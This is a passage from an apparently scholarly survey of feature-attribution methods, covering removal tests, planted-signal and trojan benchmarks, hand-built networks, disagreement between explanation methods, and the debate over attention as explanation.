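No removal test is generally accepted, and researchers still use the original curves despite knowing their faults. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, and repeats the test with two kinds of replacement for the removed features because the choice can affect the result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also found that deletion and insertion rankings are highly sensitive to the replacement.

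Tests for language models face the same difficulty. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at a time and counts how often the prediction flips, instead of measuring the drop in probability. It notes that a test based on the drop should in theory favour Value Zeroing, an attribution method that measures nearly the same thing. Sarpong and Commey list several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness, including one that checks only completeness, a property Integrated Gradients has by design.

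A reasonable minimum is to test several replacements for the removed features and include a random ranking, as Poolpol and colleagues did. A method that beats the random ranking under every replacement has probably found something the network uses. But when the tests disagree, further removal tests cannot show which is right, because nobody knows which features an ordinary trained network relied on.

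## Tests with a known right answer

Researchers can check an explanation directly if they already know which feature a network relies on. They plant a signal in the training data, such as a watermark on every picture of one class, and confirm that the trained network uses it. They then check whether the attribution highlights the signal. This test closely resembles one of the main uses promised for attribution, which is finding a spurious signal before anyone relies on the model.

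### Forcing a network to use the signal

Planting a signal does not guarantee that the network will use it. If every X-ray from a cancer centre carries a timestamp, a network may learn to rely on the timestamp, or it may learn to recognise tumours instead. If it relies only on tumours, an attribution map that does not highlight the timestamp is correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier test that paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds. A network trained on those pictures could do well using the animal alone, the background alone, or both.

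They first corrupt the original labels, keeping each with probability *r* and flipping it otherwise, then add the signal according to the new labels. When *r* is 0.5, the labels are random and the original content of the pictures does not help predict them, so a network that does well must be using the signal. Guessing alone would reach 95% accuracy on 200 test images less than once in 10⁴³ attempts.

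The score is the share of the attribution that falls in the region *F* where the signal can appear:

share(*F*) = Σ_(i in F) |φ_i| / Σ_(all i) |φ_i|

*F* has to include every such place because a network can also use a signal's absence. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network may use only the top edge and assign an image to the second class because that edge has no watermark.

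### Heatmaps of bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several easily confused bird species and trained 100 networks to tell pairs of species apart. They assigned the labels at random and added the signal to only one class, as a blur, a change in brightness or hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all their attribution should have fallen inside *F*.

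None of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, so the maps for the unmarked class could easily mislead people about why the network made its prediction.

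The team also varied *r* so that the birds carried some information. The Shapley value then gives a minimum for the signal's share. If *r* = 0.7 and the network has perfect accuracy, the signal adds 0.5 to the accuracy when it comes first and at least 0.3 when it comes after the bird. The average is at least 0.4 out of a total gain of 0.5, or 80%. As *r* rose, SHAP's scores for the watermark fell as expected, but its scores for the other signals did not, even though SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

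The low shares don't prove that a viewer would overlook the signal, because faint speckle adds up over a large picture. If a watermark covers 5% of the image and is ten times as bright as everything else on the map, it is easy to see, but its share is only 34%. The failure to follow changes in *r* is stronger evidence against the methods.

### Shortcuts in text

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. Their network exceeded 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

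In a second test, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and the other half contained decoys. One network put almost all its attention on the informative articles, but retraining did not reliably reproduce this result. Over 11 runs with the informative articles in the first half, these articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

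The network was an LSTM, an older kind of language network that reads a text word by word, so the vector for each word also contains information about its neighbours. The network may therefore have detected the articles through the vectors of the words next to them. If so, the attention weights would accurately record which vectors the network combined but would be a poor guide to which words mattered.

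The team also tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. The selection is part of the model, so these are not post-hoc explanations. Nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly in the first test, but in the second they also picked decoys, especially when the team trained the selection step by reinforcement learning. A reader would assume that the decoys had influenced the classification.

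Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used real texts with their original labels and added examples in which special tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, a single token determines it. In another, the token does so only if a second special token is also present, and in a third, the label depends on the order of two tokens. Real shortcuts can also involve several words. For example, some classifiers of film reviews make little use of the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

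The team tested the networks on texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, to confirm that the networks used them. These networks were at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained on the original data got 50%. The next table gives the results for short film-review sentences. Each score is the fraction of the planted tokens that the attribution method ranked at the top, so for a pair of tokens, 0.5 can mean that the method always found one and missed the other.

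| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder-token baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
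| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The simplest method was nearly perfect on BERT, a transformer, but found only about half of each two-token shortcut in the LSTM. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Each word's gradient is a vector, and averaging its entries instead of taking its length lowered the BERT scores from about 1 to between 0.41 and 0.45. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 for Integrated Gradients made little difference.

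These are the best results for attribution among the planted-signal tests, but the case is easy because the original texts never contained the special tokens and a complete shortcut always decides the label. The results also show that a method's success on one architecture is weak evidence of success on another. Zhou and colleagues sensibly advise training a model that must use a known feature and trying the method on it before explaining the real model.

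### Gradients that highlight the wrong half

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) found a reason why gradients can highlight useless parts of an image. Each image in the experiment stacks two squares in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a line pattern that is the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction.

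When the digit's position varied between the top and bottom squares, the gradient maps highlighted both squares, even though only one held the digit. When the digit was always on top, the maps highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the first result feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their signal.

They prove that this can happen in a simplified version. Suppose an input has ten positions. One of the first five contains the label, +1 or −1, and all the other positions contain 0. An extremely wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes by the largest possible margin and still have a gradient that is equally large at each of the first five positions, for every input.

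A gradient can be correct without showing which position decided a particular case. For example, a classifier that adds up the first five numbers is always right, and its gradient is 1 at each of those positions, including the four that are empty. This gradient is correct because a signal in any of the five positions would change the output. Gradient times input would identify the deciding position here, because the empty positions contain zeros, but it would not reliably remove the pattern of lines, which is not made of zeros.

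Networks trained on images altered slightly to fool them (adversarial training) highlighted only the digit. The same contrast appeared on real photographs when Shah and colleagues retrained networks on either the highest-gradient or the lowest-gradient pixels of each image. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-gradient pixels were more useful when fewer than 40% remained. This test has the weaknesses of ROAR, but the stacked squares support the same conclusion without retraining.

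### Signals that nobody is looking for

All these researchers knew what the maps should highlight, but an engineer who receives a finished model for reading X-rays usually does not. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation.

The team used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They called a model spurious if adding the signal to images of other classes switched the prediction to the class with the planted signal more than 85% of the time. For a normal model, that rate had to stay below 10% for every class and signal. Below, "flawed" refers to the spurious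 models and "sound" to the normal ones.

Four measures compare heatmaps using SSIM, the index of visual similarity that the randomisation tests also used:

- **Known signal:** the flawed model's map of an image with the signal, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the flawed and sound models' maps of the same ordinary image. High is bad, because nothing in the flawed model's map would alert the user.
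- **False alarm:** the two models' maps of the same image with the signal. High is bad, because only the flawed model uses the signal.
- **False alarm against the ideal:** the sound model's map of an image with the signal, compared with the ideal map for the flawed model. High is bad.

The team treats scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the tag and the second is for the blur. The last column is for the tag only.

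| Images and method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, gradient | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Hand, SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Hand, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Hand, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.51 | 0.61 |
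| Knee, gradient | 0.51 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Knee, SmoothGrad | 0.49 / 0.18 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Knee, Integrated Gradients | 0.47 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.45 / 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Knee, Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 / 0.29 | 0.42 / 0.38 | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.41 / 0.33 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.73 |
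| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 / 0.31 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.68 / 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.81 |

The maps matched the ideal reasonably well for the tag and the stripes, but badly for the blur. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using attribution to confirm a suspicion about a visible signal. The user has to explain the class that goes with the signal, on images that contain it.

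Even this use is risky, because the sound models' maps also resembled the ideal map for a flawed model. For plain gradients on dog photographs, the sound model's similarity score was 0.76, higher than the flawed model's 0.71. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the model depended on it.

The appendix also casts doubt on the figures, because it lists other scores for the hand X-rays under labels the paper does not define. The label "SISM-GT" seems to mean the known-signal measure. If so, plain gradients scored 0.70 on the blur in the appendix but 0.21 in the main comparison.

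### What supports the conclusion about unknown signals

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution does not reveal a signal unless the user already suspects it, but the cause-for-concern scores only weakly support this. For three of the four methods, the scores lie between 0.22 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or close to it on the team's own scale. The flawed and sound models' maps of ordinary images therefore looked different, and by the measure's logic that difference could have alerted a user. Only Guided Backpropagation gave clearly similar maps.

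But a difference between maps is not enough to warn of a flaw, because two sound models trained from different random starting points may also produce different maps. The table does not compare such models. The engineer also has only one model, with no sound version to compare it with.

Even a perfectly faithful map of an ordinary X-ray cannot reveal that a model relies on hospital tags, because the X-ray has no tag to highlight. An engineer will notice that a model relies on such a signal only if they happen to explain an image that contains it and recognise it as irrelevant, which is easy for a hospital tag but hard for a blurred background.

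The two other kinds of explanation in the study have the same limitation. TCAV, a concept-based method, measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the team supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. When the team tested only medical concepts, such as parts of the hand, the flawed model looked normal. The third kind ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For a flawed model, it returned more images with the signal, but only if the user started from an image that contained it.

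### The blinded study

The other support comes from people. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group blinded. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the predictions. The median ratings were as follows:

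| Explanation | Sound model, blinded | Sound model, informed | Flawed model, blinded | Flawed model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led blinded participants to reject the flawed model, defined as a median below 3. Among informed participants, only those given TCAV rejected it. This is a poor result given that the informed participants had been warned, and it contrasts with the husky and wolf demonstration, where the snow was easy to spot.

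The ratings favor explanations slightly more than the main result does. On a five-point scale, blinded participants gave the flawed model a median of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they also rated the flawed model below the sound one. So the explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to stop the deployment. These medians are coarse, though, and informed participants who saw only predictions preferred the flawed model to the sound one, which is probably noise.

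### A classifier that reads the heatmaps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of an unknown signal that people can't see. They replaced the human user with a classifier that predicts from a single explanation whether the model being explained is flawed. The score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

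For each signal, the team trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on those of the other 30. With Integrated Gradients, its accuracy was 72% to 83% on flat shapes and 99% to 100% on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that lacked the signal and came from classes that never had it, although the team could see nothing suspicious in the maps for those images.

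This contradicts any claim that the maps contain no trace of the problem, but it does not help the engineer much. The classifier had learned from 140 models, half of them flawed by the same signal it was later tested on, so the signal was unknown only in the sense that nobody described it. An engineer cannot prepare such training data for a signal that nobody has thought of. The results also cover only one attribution method and toy images.

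The criticism of the SSIM scores is more damaging. Cardozo and colleagues made artificial heatmaps, some ideal and some pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.00 on the known-signal measure and the noise scored 0.97, while both scored about 0.99 on the cause-for-concern measure. Cardozo and colleagues' own score separated the two clearly, with 0.82 for the ideal maps and 0.51 for the noise.

Adebayo and colleagues had reported almost zero similarity between random images, so the two teams' SSIM scores can't be on the same scale. The constant in the SSIM formula may explain the difference, because it pushes the score towards 1 when the values on both maps are small. Labels such as "weak" and "moderate" mean little without a noise map for comparison.

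### Losing to a blank map

In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used trojans, an idea from computer security, as their planted signals. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. For example, they fine-tuned an ImageNet network to classify any photograph with a smiley-face sticker as a bullfrog. The sticker triggers worked on at least 85% of the images they were meant for.

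The team then ran 16 attribution methods from the Captum library on 100 photographs with stickers. They scored each map by its total pixel-by-pixel distance from a mask that is 1 on the sticker and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but most almost never beat a blank map. Only occlusion, the sliding-square method from 2013, frequently beat the blank map.

Casper and colleagues caution that a map can be informative without matching the sticker exactly. They add that a blank map is still an easy baseline to beat, since a map highlighting only one pixel of the sticker would do better.

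A sticker covers 64 × 64 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so the blank map's distance from the mask is 4,096. If a method gives every sticker pixel 0.5 and every other pixel 0.1, its distance is 2,048 + 4,608 = 6,656. It scores worse than the blank map, even though its sticker is five times as bright as the rest and easy to see.

A later version of the paper, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, drops the blank map and uses correlation with the mask, on which the map in this example would score a perfect 1. The methods still did poorly. On two networks, only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though plain gradients, LIME and a few others beat it slightly on average. The finding therefore mostly holds under a fairer measure, but the blank-map result is a poor summary of it.

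Occlusion may have had an advantage because the stickers were compact squares, much like the patch it slides over the image. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion works poorly on very small features, very large ones, and sets of features. They add that real faults may be harder to find than trojans, which tend to create an unusually strong link between trigger and output.

### Networks with weights set by hand

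Even a network that uses the planted signal may use only part of it. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a heatmap that ignored the centre would have been correct. This is a problem for any test that compares a heatmap with the whole planted signal, as the sticker test does. It matters less for the share that Zhou and colleagues measured, which does not require the heatmap to fill the region.

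Zhang and colleagues avoid the uncertainty by not training the network at all. They set its weights by hand so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common colour. To detect a colour (R, G, B), it uses

*C*(r, g, b) = ReLU(*I*_R(r) + *I*_G(g) + *I*_B(b) − 2)

Each *I* is a small group of ReLUs that outputs 1 if its input is the right number and 0 if it is any other whole number. The result is 3 − 2 = 1 if all three match and 0 if only two do. Every pixel of a counted colour therefore matters equally, and background pixels don't matter.

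With the answer known for every pixel, the team could trace failures to particular settings:

- Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed when it was black.
- LIME passed or failed depending on the algorithm that divided the image into patches.
- Deep SHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.
- Grad-CAM found the pixels that counted for the answer, but blurred their edges.

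Two of the most popular methods worked or failed depending on the difference between dark grey and black, which is invisible to most people. A real photograph usually has no single correct background colour to choose.

The team also used the network to check the removal tests. They added connections that make it behave unpredictably when it sees an unfamiliar colour, as a trained network might when a test blacks out pixels. They then compared each test's ranking of attribution methods with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement:

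| Test | Without unpredictable behaviour | With unpredictable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N, which removes random sets of pixels | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When the model behaved unpredictably, the insertion test's ranking was unrelated to the correct one. This is the most direct evidence that out-of-distribution inputs can make a removal test unreliable, although the size of the effect depends on how the team designed the misbehaviour.

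A hand-built colour counter is much simpler than a network that has learned to read X-rays, and Zhang and colleagues claim only that failing their test counts against a method. Passing does not guarantee that a method will work on a complicated network, but a method that fails needs separate evidence before anyone trusts it there.

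## When methods disagree about the same prediction

Unlike a network built by hand, an ordinary model has no known correct attribution to check against, so many data scientists run several methods on the same prediction and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often the methods disagree and what people do about it.

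The team interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The team recruited them through the companies' explainability groups, so they probably notice disagreement more than most users do.

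Nearly all the data scientists (24) thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME's are the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP's are shares of the output. They cared about which features came top (21 people), the signs of those features (19), their order (18), and the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score (16). One described two explanations of a refused loan. A past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first explanation and against it in the second. The data scientist would have trusted the prediction only with the first.

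### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision, and we rank the features by the size of their scores, ignoring the signs:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | age, +0.5 | age, −0.6 |
| 2 | income, +0.4 | debt, −0.4 |
| 3 | debt, −0.3 | savings, +0.2 |
| 4 | savings, +0.1 | income, +0.1 |

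Four of the measures look only at the top *k* features. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

With *k* = 3, both lists contain age and debt, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, which leaves age and gives 1/3. Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign, which leaves debt and also gives 1/3. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign, so it is 0.

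The other two measures use all the features, or a set that the user picks. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, here four out of six. The rank correlation is 0.4, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

The same two explanations can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and some of the agreement is due to chance. The team compared the top five features in each explanation, but one of its datasets has only seven features. Any two top-five lists for that dataset must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. The team treated scores below 0.75 as real disagreement, and random rankings on this dataset would average 0.71, only slightly below that threshold.

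### Tables, news text and photographs

The experiments compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Two of the four datasets were tables. COMPAS has seven features of criminal defendants and a risk rating from software used by American courts, and German Credit has twenty features of loan applicants. The other two were AG News, a collection of sentences from news articles, and ImageNet.

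On COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning the two rankings ran in roughly opposite directions. Plain gradients did agree strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed well with either method in the second. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and it was at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression.

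The news classifier was an LSTM, and the team compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical text. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1. This measure is harsh because a word ranked third by one method and fourth by the other counts as a complete miss, and two random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02. Feature agreement reached 0.61 for plain gradients and gradient times input, against 0.25 by chance. The methods found some of the same words, but would usually give a user different answers about which word was most important or second most important.

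On photographs, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, while LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches, had one of about 0.90. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely the features divide the image. That is plausible, but the two pairs also differ in method. LIME and KernelSHAP are similar methods that both fit a linear model to masked images, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had already disagreed on tabular data. The team also used existing object outlines as patches, which probably left few patches to rank in each image. Comparing gradient methods on the same patches would have separated these causes.

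### How practitioners chose

The team then ran an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Twelve of the 25 had also been interviewed, so the interview and online samples are not independent. Each participant compared five pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on COMPAS. In 68% of these comparisons, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

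That figure depends on which examples the team picked, which the paper describes inconsistently. According to the main text, the team chose pairs with high disagreement, but according to an appendix, it chose, for each pair of methods, the defendant with the highest rank correlation between the two explanations. If the appendix is right, 68% understates the problem.

Participants who noticed a disagreement could choose one of the two explanations or answer "it depends", and they gave the latter answer 38% of the time. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0% of those that involved it. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or publication date. One participant wrote that "IG came after gradients and paper shows improvements". Another third were based on which explanation better matched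 the participant's intuition, and 23% on the view that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

Few of these are good reasons. Choosing the more intuitive explanation favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and it would hide the kind of odd behaviour that an explanation is supposed to expose. Relying on the theory is not much safer, since Bilodeau and colleagues used completeness and linearity to prove how little one can infer from the scores.

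Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's often-repeated figure of 86% who use ad hoc rules or are unsure is therefore 12 of these 14 people. Measuring faithfulness is the best of these approaches, but it requires choosing a measure first. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares such measures on tabular data, points out that there are so many that users still do not know how to proceed.

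### Different neighbourhoods, different answers

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the model that recognises a dog from its nose and eyes, occlusion and Shapley values gave different scores, and both were correct by their own definitions. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended this point to eight methods. They showed that each one approximates the model *f* with a linear model *g* in some neighbourhood of the input *x*:

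*g** = the linear *g* with the smallest average of ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*, ξ), for ξ drawn from *Z*

Here ξ is a random change to the input, *Z* is the distribution of such changes, and ℓ measures how badly *g* matches *f* on the changed input. The coefficients of *g** are the attribution. The methods differ in the changes they consider and in what *g* has to match:

| Method | Changes to the input | What *g* has to match |
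|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | vanishingly small noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Gaussian noise | outputs |
| Gradient times input | scaling the input down very slightly | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | scaling the input by anything from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Occlusion | removing one feature at a time | outputs |
| LIME | removing random sets, with more weight on small ones | outputs |
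| KernelSHAP | removing random sets, with Shapley weights | outputs |

In the saturated one-input network from earlier, for example, the gradient of 0 correctly describes the flat curve around *x* = 2, and the Integrated Gradients score of 1 correctly describes the rise from the baseline.

Methods can disagree even about a linear model. Take *f* = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), with zero as the baseline. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad give the weights, 2 and 1, so they rank the first feature higher. The other methods in the table, apart from C-LIME, give weight times input, 2 and 5, so they rank the second higher. Han and colleagues confirmed this split with a linear regression that predicts countries' life expectancy, and it matches the two groups of methods that Krishna and colleagues found on COMPAS. A good part of the measured disagreement therefore comes from comparing slopes with contributions,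 which need not rank features in the same order.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve. For example, a line of slope 1 through zero fits the function |*t*| perfectly for *t* between 0 and 1 but is wrong by 2 at *t* = −1, and every line through zero is wrong by at least 1 somewhere between −1 and 1. The theorem is not very surprising, but it rules out a single best method for all purposes.

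They advise choosing a method that would exactly recover the model if the model were linear. For continuous features, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME qualify because they return the weights. For yes/no features, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion qualify. For features with several discrete values, none of the eight methods qualifies. This rule is better than choosing by publication date, but it assumes that the user wants weights. An investor who wants to know where existing money came from, as in Ancona and colleagues' example, needs weight times input.

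Removal tests cannot determine which method to use either, because their rankings depend on how they remove features. On a neural network trained on the life-expectancy data, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the test replaced features with zeros, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise. Ju and colleagues found the same pattern with text.

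Disagreement alone is weak evidence of a fault in any one method. The fault lies more in how people use the scores, because a bar chart labelled "feature importance" does not show which neighbourhood or baseline was used. However, not every disagreement can be excused by saying that the methods measure different things. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT do not fit the framework. A method can also fit its neighbourhood perfectly when that neighbourhood is useless to the user. For example, Integrated Gradients failed on the colour counter because the baseline was black instead of dark grey.

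Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that their explanations are correct. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, for example, can agree because both copy an object's outline from the picture. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

### Training models whose explanations agree

Another response is to change the model until the methods agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

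(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

The disagreement term compares the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients for each training example. It falls as the correlation between the two sets of scores rises, and it combines ordinary correlation with rank correlation because each can miss differences. For example, two explanations can have nearly identical scores but different rankings if many scores are close together. The developer uses λ to set how much accuracy to give up for agreement.

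The team tested this on small neural networks for three tabular datasets. On the California Housing data with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between gradients and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96% on new examples. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity prices, and the networks still beat linear models on all three datasets.

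A network could learn to satisfy the extra term with meaningless explanations. To test this, the team added random columns to the data and counted how often one of them ranked among the top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. For SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, the rate fell from 43.1% to under 1%. These results are encouraging, but excluding random columns is a minimal requirement and does not show that the real features are ranked correctly.

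Consensus training also made the networks more nearly linear. That fits a conjecture by Günther and colleagues that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple. Yet when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks equally close to linear by penalising large weights instead, agreement hardly improved. One likely reason is the split described above. Software usually multiplies Integrated Gradients by the input, and the two methods can then rank features differently even for a perfectly linear model.

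Like Counterfactual Training, the approach cannot be used on a finished model, and it suits someone who can accept some loss of accuracy. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that better agreement does not inherently make a model more interpretable, but there is a real danger that users will assume it does. If a bank's two explanation tools always match after this training, the staff lose the one visible sign that the scores depend on the tool.

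### The dispute over attention

The longest-running argument of this kind is about attention weights, which many NLP researchers had presented as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

They tested this mainly on LSTMs for classifying texts, answering questions and comparing sentences. The LSTM produces a vector h_t for each word, and the attention weights α_t determine how much each vector counts:

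output = σ(θ · Σ_t α_t h_t)

Here θ is a list of learned weights and σ turns the result into a probability.

Attention agreed only weakly with gradients. The team measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.37 on IMDb film reviews, so about 68% of pairs were in the same order, where chance would give 50%. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1. Scores from deleting one word at a time agreed about as poorly with attention, but much better with gradients on nearly every dataset.

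For the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the network put most of its attention on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Other weights that put most of the attention on "was" also gave 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They found such alternative weights for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital notes that the network classified as describing diabetes. A few telltale words determine that classification, and moving attention away from them did change the output.

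In an LSTM, the vectors for "waste" and "was" can both reflect the tone of the whole review. If θ · h_t is −4.6 for both, any split of attention between the two words gives the same prediction, σ(−4.6) = 0.01. In a simpler network whose vectors each represented only one word, τ for film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the replacement weights. A trained part of the network computes the attention, and Jain and Wallace had removed that part and chosen new weights for each text separately. The network reduces an average IMDb review of 179 tokens to a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights lead to the same result. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

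Their own tests began by forcing all the attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets this barely lowered the F1 scores (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect), which fell from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention can't explain much on a task that doesn't need it, so they dropped those datasets. They also retrained the network from eight random starting points and found that attention on some diabetes notes varied a lot between runs, which makes the replacement weights there less remarkable.

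Next they trained a whole network to copy the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible from the original's. On IMDb, the new network had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention. The difference in attention was smaller than Jain and Wallace had achieved text by text, but it came from one consistent model.

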